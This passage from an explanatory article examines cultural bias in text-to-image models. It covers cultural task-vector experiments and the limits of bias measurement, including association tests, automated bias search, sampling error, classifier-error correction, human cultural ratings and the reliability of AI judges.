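The figures above come from activities that were also in the training data. In another experiment, Malakouti and colleagues left out ten activities per country, trained on the rest, and tested on those ten.

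| Model | Alignment | Exaggeration | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.42 | 2.35 | 1.99 |
| Vector from generated pictures (α = 0.7) | 3.70 | 2.44 | 1.79 |
| Vector from real pictures (α = 0.7) | 3.51 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Full fine-tuning on generated pictures | 3.62 | 2.78 | 1.88 |

On new activities, the vector from generated pictures improved alignment by only 0.28 points, down from 1.12. Exaggeration, which had fallen on familiar activities, rose slightly from 2.35 to 2.44, and full fine-tuning raised it by 0.43. The reason may be that the model has learned what belongs in scenes of familiar activities, but for new ones it adds whatever pictures from that country tend to contain. The study did not test this explanation. Because the test used only 160 cases, the slight rise could be chance, but the larger rise after full fine-tuning is less likely to be.

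No regional model's training set covers everything that users ask for. Fanar's 23,000 search terms widen its coverage but still leave subjects out. A test limited to subjects from the training data would overstate how well the model represents the rest of life in the region.

### Learning a country from generated pictures

Surprisingly, AI-generated pictures made better training data than real ones. In the main test, vectors from generated pictures scored 4.56 for alignment and vectors from real pictures scored 3.89, though the real-picture vectors exaggerated slightly less (1.94 against 2.00). People from ten countries compared the results for their own country and chose the picture from the generated-picture vector as more faithful in 62.1% of cases. The researchers note that a web search for real pictures returns some irrelevant ones. Generated pictures, by contrast, nearly always show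 what the prompt asked for.

Three commercial generators, DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the synthetic pictures. All are far stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the older model could learn a lot from them. But it learned to depict each country as they do, including any tropes, and nobody from those countries chose the pictures. Two of the three generators are from OpenAI, which also made the judge, GPT-4o. The human preferences make it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact of the judge, but those raters chose the more faithful picture and did not rate exaggeration separately.

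The quality of the generators mattered more than their number. When the researchers added pictures from three open models, alignment fell from 4.56 to 4.26 and exaggeration rose from 2.00 to 2.18. They suspect these pictures were noisier and more stereotyped.

They also found a way to reduce the exaggeration in countries with few real pictures. For the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, they had vectors from both real and generated data, so they could calculate the average difference between the two and add it to another country's synthetic vector:

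corrected τ_t = synthetic τ_t + average of (real τ_s − synthetic τ_s)

where t is the target country and s runs over the five source countries. In the 11 target countries, which included Nigeria, Indonesia and Mexico, exaggeration fell from 2.07 to 1.85. Alignment fell too, from 4.56 to 4.42, and overall faithfulness hardly changed. Real photographs of Western life thus made pictures of other countries less exaggerated, perhaps because the correction made them look more like ordinary photographs. That still gives the model no new knowledge of the 11 countries.

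### One country's training changes another's pictures

Regional training can also affect pictures of places outside the region. The researchers applied Iran's vector to Stable Diffusion and then averaged it with the vectors of the United States and China. The table shows faithfulness for four countries.

| Vectors applied | Iran | Turkey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 2.64 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
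| Iran | 3.89 | 3.12 | 2.80 | 2.48 |
| Iran and United States | 3.73 | 3.16 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| Iran, United States and China | 3.45 | 2.78 | 3.82 | 4.30 |

Iran's vector made pictures of the United States and China much worse, although the prompts for those pictures had nothing to do with Iran. It improved pictures of Turkey, which had no vector of its own in the mix. Adding more countries then removed most of the improvement in pictures of Iran, and China's vector did not improve pictures of China.

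This suggests two further tests for a model like Fanar. The first would check whether its pictures of Norway or Japan have become less accurate, which matters if Qatari users also rely on it for those. The second would check whether data from the Gulf improves its pictures of Lebanon and Morocco or makes them look like the Gulf. Pictures of Turkey scored higher with Iran's vector, which is encouraging, but a judge may also give a higher score to a picture that looks generically Middle Eastern.

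Malakouti and colleagues reduced the interference by showing the model pictures from the other countries while it learned one, and penalising changes in how its internal layers responded to them. Iran's vector had lowered average alignment across the four countries from 3.42 to 2.87 without this penalty, but the average rose to 3.73 when they applied it. Some interference remained when they combined several countries.

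Countries without training pictures are harder to depict faithfully. Using a standard method to merge the vectors of the 15 other countries gave a faithfulness score of 3.43, worse than the original model's 3.75. The researchers then gave more weight to countries whose clothes, objects and settings, as described by language models, resembled those of the target country. This raised the score to 3.82, still well below the 4.46 for a country's own vector. For 10 of 11 countries, people from that country ranked these pictures above those from both the original model and the standard merge. Borrowing from similar countries can therefore help where data is missing, but it can't supply what makes a country different from them.

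### One vector for a whole country

Iran and India each have a single cultural vector, which changes the model in the same way for every prompt about that country, whatever the region, religion, class or age of the people in the picture. Malakouti and colleagues acknowledge that using countries as stand-ins for cultures misses the diversity within them. They suggest developing finer vectors next, but these would require data that captures such differences and people who know them well.

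Smaller units would not solve the whole problem. A vector for Kerala could still make every family in Kerala look alike, and someone would have to decide which groups get a vector. In *Back to the Communities*, evaluators attributed some mixing of neighbouring cultures to migration and political ties, so the boundaries between groups are not always clear.

The scoring favours uniformity here as well. GPT-4o's instructions define the top alignment score as "Exactly as expected for this country", so a Christian wedding in Iran or a vegetarian barbecue in Texas could be realistic and still lose points. The researchers also generated all the test pictures from one fixed random seed, which makes comparisons between models fairer but reveals little about the range of pictures a prompt can produce. The evaluation method in *Culture in Action* also measures diversity, but the study of cultural vectors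 reports only alignment, exaggeration and hallucination.

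## How is bias measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Researchers measure bias in four main ways. They count who appears in the training data, test which words and pictures a model represents with similar vectors, generate many pictures from fixed prompts and count the people in them, or ask members of the depicted group to review the pictures. Each method can detect bias that the others miss.

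A dataset audit can find a skew before anyone trains a model on the data. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, searched LAION-400M for captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Of the 18,742 such captions for "nurse", 69% referred to women. But an audit can't show how strongly a model will reproduce the skew, because that also depends on the wording of captions and prompts, on training and on sampling.

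An association test measures the relative closeness of vectors in an encoder such as CLIP. It needs no generated pictures, so researchers can test thousands of words with little computation. However, it doesn't measure how often an image generator will draw a female nurse.

Repeated generation measures the output users get, and it works on closed commercial products, but it covers only the prompts and attributes the researchers chose. Contreras has not released the full set of 75 prompts, to keep developers from tuning their models to the test, but this also prevents anyone else from rerunning it exactly.

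Reviewers from the group shown in a picture can notice errors that nobody thought to list, such as a drum missing an essential part. They can also judge whether the picture is demeaning, which can't be measured by counting people. But review is slow, and reviewers often disagree.

### Association tests since So-B-IT

Earlier tests of CLIP had mostly used short lists of words, many of them about crime. In 2024, Hamidieh and colleagues published So-B-IT, a list of 374 words under ten headings, including occupation, health, religion and politics. They took some words from earlier lists and added about 40% of the words that GPT-3.5 suggested.

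For each word, they retrieved the 100 closest pictures from FairFace, which is balanced by race and gender. They then measured how evenly the 100 pictures were divided among the groups:

evenness = −Σ_g p_g · log(p_g) / log(G)

Here p_g is the share of the pictures that show group g, and G is the number of groups. The value is 1 when the groups have equal shares and 0 when all the pictures show one group. With two genders, a 90 to 10 split gives 0.47.

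Hamidieh and colleagues tested four CLIP models and found that gender bias was strongest for occupations, while racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. One of the models, which other researchers had debiased for gender, had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. Compared with OpenAI's original CLIP, it associated "ambitious" and "rich" more with White people and "terrorist" even more with Middle Eastern men. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that correcting one bias can worsen another. Their warning is sensible, but the debiased and original models also differ in architecture (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16), so the debiasing may not explain the whole difference.

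Looking only at the top 100 pictures makes a bias seem larger than it is on average. Suppose similarity scores follow a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the averages differ by half a standard deviation. The groups overlap heavily, yet about 85% of the top 0.1% of pictures would come from the group with the higher average. That figure is right for someone who uses CLIP to search and sees only the first results, but it is misleading as a description of the typical picture.

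Lists of each group's "most associated" words need similar care, because some word always ranks first, however weak its association. For Middle Eastern faces, the top crime word was "terrorist", with a large score of 1.05 standard deviations. For Black faces, the top political word was "populist", but its score of −0.07 shows no positive association.

Later studies applied association tests to many more models and checked the results against the training data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models in 2025, and Girrbach and colleagues showed that gender counts in LAION-400M predict much of CLIP's gender bias. Comparing scores with training data makes them easier to interpret than So-B-IT's scores were, at least for gender.

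### Searching for biases nobody has listed

A test that uses a fixed list of words or attributes can't reveal a bias its designers did not think of. Open-ended detection tries to avoid this limit by having a language model propose possible biases and a vision-language model check the pictures for them.

*OpenBias* (D'Incà and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes its steps. Given a collection of ordinary captions, a language model proposes possible biases for each caption, along with the classes for each bias and a question to ask about the picture. For "a person cooking dinner", it might propose gender, with the classes "man" and "woman", and kitchen style, with "modern" and "traditional". The generator then makes several pictures for each caption from different starting noise, and a vision-language model answers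 the questions about them. The more the answers concentrate on one class, the stronger the bias. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, the results agreed with existing tests for known biases and with human judgement.

Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, start from a single prompt. GPT-3 proposes the kinds of bias that might matter for it and writes variants, such as "a female computer programmer" and "a male computer programmer". The generator makes 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each variant. A vision-language model then lists the concepts in each set, and the two lists give a similarity score:

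similarity = Σ_i min(w_i, v_i) / Σ_i max(w_i, v_i)

Here w_i is how often concept i appears in the pictures for the original prompt, and v_i is how often it appears in those for the variant. If the plain "computer programmer" pictures have a similarity of 0.7 to the male set and 0.3 to the female set, each similarity is 0.2 from their mean of 0.5. The largest possible distance with two variants is 0.5, so the bias score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A score of 0 is supposed to mean little bias, but it also results when the original pictures resemble neither variant, for example because the language model's variants miss what is unusual about the pictures.

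Both methods need someone to supply captions or prompts. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for biased prompts automatically. A language model writes a first batch, the system scores each prompt, and the model then writes variations on the most biased ones. To score a prompt, the system compares the generated pictures with written descriptions of what the prompt could reasonably mean. If no picture comes close to a description, the generator has probably ignored that possibility. For "a photo of a nurse", three generators mostly drew women, as expected. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also drew most of the nurses in black and white, and FLUX.1 Schnell often gave them masks, patterns that a count of men and women would miss.

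The score is calculated from an encoder's vectors, so the encoder's weaknesses affect it. Cohen and colleagues ranked occupations by bias and compared the ranking with how one-sided each job is in US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72 with CLIP, but 0.63 and 0.62 with two versions of SigLIP. They chose CLIP because it matched the statistics best, so 0.72 is a slightly optimistic estimate.

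An automatic search also tends to pick prompts that scored badly by chance. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept 1,831 of 4,705 scenes because at least one of two model judges rated Qwen-Image's pictures as leaning towards a stereotype. When they generated new pictures for 300 of these scenes, 61.2% leaned that way, compared with 8.7% for 300 rejected scenes. The selection had found real biases, but a sizeable minority did not reappear.

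Detection rates for such systems are hard to compare. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports a rate of up to 98.7% for general biases, well above that of *OpenBias*. But people had removed ambiguous images from the test, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each detection was correct. The rate for unfiltered images is probably lower.

### How many pictures are enough?

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of "an engineer" and 80 of them show men. Another 100 pictures from different noise would give a slightly different number. The usual 95% margin is

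margin = 1.96 · √[p · (1 − p) / n] = 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.078

If 80 of a generator's 100 pictures show men, the margin of error is about 8 points, so its long-run share of men is probably between 72% and 88%. With only 25 pictures, the margin would be about 16 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. In Contreras's test, Amazon's Nova Canvas drew 64% men in male-dominated jobs, but that figure is based on about 25 pictures and has a margin of about 19 points.

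Comparing two generators requires even more pictures because both results are uncertain. If one draws 80 men in 100 pictures and the other draws 70, the difference is 10 points with a margin of error of 12 points, so it could be due to chance. The formula also fails at the extremes. If all 100 pictures show men, it gives a margin of zero, although a generator that draws women 3% of the time would produce such a set about once in 20 tries.

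Generating more pictures per prompt does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men varied between wordings with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in two versions of Stable Diffusion. An average over five wordings would then have a standard error of 12/√5, or about 5 points, even with a million pictures for each wording. Using many wordings with a few pictures each therefore usually gives a better estimate than using a few wordings with many pictures each.

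### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

The margin also assumes that every label is right. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for men and 90% accurate for women, and 95% of the pictures really show men. It labels 90% of the men correctly and 10% of the women wrongly as men, so it reports

0.95 · 0.90 + 0.05 · 0.10 = 0.86

or 86% men. It turns far more men into women than women into men, simply because there are more men to mislabel. When a classifier makes the same share of errors for both groups, its results always shift towards an even split, and the generator looks less biased than it is.

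If the accuracy is known, researchers can reverse the calculation:

true share = (reported share − error rate for women) / (accuracy for men + accuracy for women − 1)

The corrected share is (0.86 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.80, so with 100 pictures it grows from 6.8 points to 8.5. Sometimes the correction gives an impossible result, such as turning a reported share of 92% into 102.5%, usually because of chance or a wrong estimate of the accuracy.

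A classifier that is more accurate for one group than another can make a balanced set of images look biased. If it recognises 98% of men but only 85% of women, it will label 56.5% of an evenly split set as men. Researchers therefore need to know both accuracies, measured on pictures like the ones they want to label, because accuracy on real photographs may not hold for generated faces.

Published accuracy figures don't always cover every kind of error. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 30 kinds of detail in 66,240 pictures. It tested the model on pictures generated from prompts that named one attribute, such as "a photo of a male bartender", and the model reported that attribute 90.2% of the time on average. Some of the misses may have occurred because the image generator drew something else. Because every picture was supposed to show the named attribute,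 the test could not measure how often the model reports something that isn't there. A separate comparison with three human annotators on 1,200 pictures covered more realistic cases.

### The same job in different words

Prompt wording can change a result even when the words seem unrelated to gender. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that writes occupation prompts designed to produce more skewed pictures. The program raised the share of men mainly by introducing words that ordinary prompts for the same jobs had not contained. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) instead traces a bias back to particular words in the prompt. Such searches show how skewed the pictures can become, but they don't measure the skew a typical user would see.

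Some associations hardly depend on the prompt's wording. Kolli and colleagues used four generators to depict 92 occupations in related settings, in unrelated settings and with no setting specified. Scene composition and camera angle changed most, but apparent gender and other demographic cues, typical clothes and the tools of the job remained common in all three conditions. For these traits at least, a plain prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" gives a reasonable indication of what the generators produce in other settings.

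Their measure of this stability can mislead, however. For each label, it is

consistency = share of pictures with the label / (1 + spread between conditions)

with both in percentage points. For dancers shown as women, three generators scored 100, which means every dancer was a woman. FLUX.1 scored 19.7. That looks like a large improvement, but a generator that draws 98% women with a spread of four points between conditions would also score 19.6. So would one that draws 19.6% women in every condition. The score can't distinguish a strong bias that varies slightly from a weak one that doesn't vary.

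Neutral prompts alone can't show whether users will have trouble overriding a model's default, so a test can also include prompts that ask for the opposite of the stereotype. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each scene: a neutral one, such as "a person sprinting on a track field", and two that specified a Black or a White person. Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of the requests that matched the stereotype and 48.1% of those that contradicted it. In scenes where all three of its neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the figures were 97.3% and about 54%, and 31.0% of the pictures that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it instead.

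The amount of bias measured also depends on the image format. Park and colleagues found more bias in comics than in photos. They report that photos convey bias mostly through subtle visual cues, whereas storyboards and comics make it explicit through the order of events, the position of the characters and the text.

### People and traits that labels leave out

Most studies of gender label people as men or women. A generated person has no gender identity, so the label can describe only how the person looks to an observer. Non-binary people don't share a single appearance, and a classifier with two labels will count them all as men or women. A result of "50% women" can therefore count as perfect balance even if the generator never shows a non-binary person, or draws only a caricature when a user asks for one.

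The two labels also hide uncertainty. Contreras's tool recorded only whether a picture showed a man, so unclear cases counted as "not a man". The human rater and the tool disagreed mostly over these pictures, and the human was more willing to guess. An "unclear" label would describe them more accurately, but researchers would then have to decide whether to exclude those pictures or report them separately.

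Some traits are barely visible. Dai and colleagues tested whether judges could recognise a trait that the prompt had asked for. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, the judges recognised both the stereotyped and the opposite version in at most 12% of cases. For neutral prompts, they answered "neither" more than 70% of the time. A low rate of stereotypes for these traits is weak evidence that a generator is fair, because neither the generator nor the judge handles them reliably.

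### Asking people what a picture should show

Measuring cultural bias requires a standard for what counts as correct. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) started with statements about customs in ten countries from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website that explains migrants' cultures to Australians. GPT-4o turned these into prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates. Three people from the relevant country checked each prompt, and the researchers kept the 983 that a majority accepted. The prompts are therefore recognisable to locals, but they are based on customs chosen for an Australian audience.

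Four generators produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country scored how well each one matched its prompt, as 0, 0.5 or 1. If they gave less than 1, they noted whether the picture lacked something in the prompt (an explicit failure) or something the prompt didn't mention but they expected (an implicit one). For a prompt about families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, raters complained that the pictures showed baozi, a type of filled bun, instead of dumplings. For a Zulu ceremony, a rater said the picture lacked the animal hides that the men would wear.

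The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Nayak and colleagues report failure rates of 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones, but these are shares of the 44%. Of all ratings, about 30% recorded an explicit failure and 22% an implicit one, with some recording both. The 44% also includes partial matches, so it doesn't mean almost half the pictures were wrong. Average scores ranged from 0.63 for FLUX.1 to 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-Image. The four generators date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

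Raters flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of the pictures, depending on the generator. This probably understates the stereotyping, because each generator made only one picture per prompt, and some stereotypes are visible only across a set of pictures.

*Culture in Action* used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the expectations for its benchmark, CULTIVate. The models proposed up to ten details for each activity in each of five categories, such as clothing and the arrangement of people, and GPT-4o then removed errors and duplicates. People from seven countries marked about 90% of the details as correct. Separately, people from 11 countries rated pictures from three open generators, and some real photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5.

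This study gives average ratings but no failure rate. Faithfulness averaged 3.28 for countries in the Global North and 3.04 for those in the Global South, a small gap compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation close to 1). The United States had the highest average (3.96) and Iran the lowest (2.52), but Nigeria (3.53) scored higher than Germany, France and Spain. Each country's raters also apply their own standards, which may explain part of any difference between countries.

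Raters from the same country can also differ. In CulturalFrames, people aged 45 and over gave an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24. In Chile, the averages were 0.45 and 0.77. Random splits of the raters differed by only about 0.01, so age seems to matter. Chile's average score therefore depends on who signs up to rate, and most of the ratings from Chile came from men.

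### How well automatic scores agree with people

Both studies compared automatic scores with human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last row of the table shows how well people agreed with each other.

| Score | CulturalFrames (match with prompt) | CULTIVate (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Consistently weak | About 0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.30 | 0.48 |
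| Best specialised score | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the questions, pictures and GPT-4o prompts differed. CLIPScore is nearly useless for this purpose in both columns. Similarly, in the repeated-editing test by Seo, Choi and colleagues, CLIPScore barely changed while human ratings fell sharply.

FAITH, the specialised score in the second column, uses a vision-language model only to list what is in the picture, not to give an overall verdict. The score combines the share of expected details that appear, the share of listed details that match nothing expected, and how much more strongly the picture matches stereotypes than real photographs do. With the same vision-language model, this raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.47. The paper reports the gain as 27%, although 0.27 is the difference between the two correlations.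 FAITH did no better than asking GPT-4o, a much stronger model, for a verdict.

FAITH also has trouble with details that are correct but not on the list. Across the six generators tested, it counted roughly half of the details in the pictures as unsupported. Human raters gave an average score of just over 2 out of 5 for incorrect elements, where 1 is best, so many of the "unsupported" details were probably harmless.

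Low agreement between people limits how far any score can be trusted. Two people's ratings of exaggeration, which matters most for stereotypes, correlated at only 0.34. Malakouti and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate exaggeration in their experiments with cultural vectors, so small differences in those ratings deserve little weight.

A score that is unreliable for one picture can still be useful when averaged over thousands, because random errors largely cancel out, but averaging does not remove errors that all point in the same direction.

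### When the judge shares the generator's biases

Image generators and the vision-language models that judge their pictures often learn from similar web data, and these judges sometimes label a picture by what is common in their training data instead of what it shows. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of engineers. Eighty show clear faces, and 56 of those are men's. The other 20 faces are blurred, and careful human raters would label 10 of them as men, for a total of 66. A judge that labels engineers as men by default would label all 20 as men, for a total of 76.

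This judge classifies 90 of the 100 pictures correctly, which would be a good result in a validation test. But the standard correction for a classifier with 90% accuracy would raise its estimate from 76% to 82.5%, even further from the true 66%. The correction assumes that errors don't depend on the prompt, and here they do. With nurses, the same tendency would make the judge overcount women. If a later generator drew the same people with sharper faces, the measured bias would fall although the actual bias had not.

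When a scoring model shares an image generator's cultural biases, it can score a stereotype as accurate. *Culture in Action* reports that CLIPScore gave a higher score to a picture of "elephant ant man", an Indonesian game similar to rock-paper-scissors, when the picture contained actual elephants. More generally, such scores rose as images became more exaggerated, while human ratings of faithfulness fell.

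Stronger judges reduce this problem but don't remove it. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.53 for FLUX.1 pictures and 0.48 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 0.27 for Qwen-Image. People also agreed less about Qwen-Image (0.40), perhaps because its mistakes are subtler. If so, judges may become less reliable as generators improve, though three generators are too few to establish a trend.

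A judge model's explanation isn't a reliable check either. Nayak and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reasons with those of human raters, and four language models rated the overlap at 2.19 out of 5 on average. Giving GPT-4o the human raters' instructions raised the overlap to 2.37 and the correlation of its scores with theirs from 0.30 to 0.32. In another experiment, adding cultural details to 200 prompts raised the average score GPT-4o gave the pictures from 7.3 to 8.4. No people rated the new pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

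A second judge from another company helps show which conclusions are safe. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 label the same neutral pictures from Qwen-Image. Qwen3-VL labelled 52.5% of them as stereotyped and GPT-5.4 labelled 37.0%. The gap comes mostly from GPT-5.4 choosing "neither" more often, and the two gave opposite labels to only 0.8% of the pictures. Of the pictures that each judge assigned to one side, it labelled about 91% as stereotyped. The direction of the bias is therefore much more certain than its overall rate. Neither rate applies to prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues had selected scenes in which this generator tended to produce a stereotype.

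Two automatic judges can still agree because they learned the same stereotype, so some human ratings are necessary. In the same study, 12 people rated pictures from 100 of the scenes, and their ratings correlated at 0.76 and 0.78 with those of the two judges used to select the scenes. That is much better than the results for culture, probably because a person's apparent gender or race is easier to recognise than a wrongly served meal. The most useful check compares human and automatic labels separately for each group and type of prompt, since high overall agreement can hide errors that all favour the same group.

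The table lists the access that each method requires and its main weakness.

| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Training images and captions | Doesn't show what the model will produce |
| Association test | The encoder's vectors | Measures closeness, not how often a bias appears in output |
| Repeated generation from fixed prompts | Ability to generate many pictures | Depends on the chosen prompts and on accurate labels |
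| Open-ended detection | Same, plus a language model and a vision-language model | The models may overlook biases they share with the generator |
| Review by people from the group shown | Pictures and suitable reviewers | Slow, with small samples and frequent disagreement |
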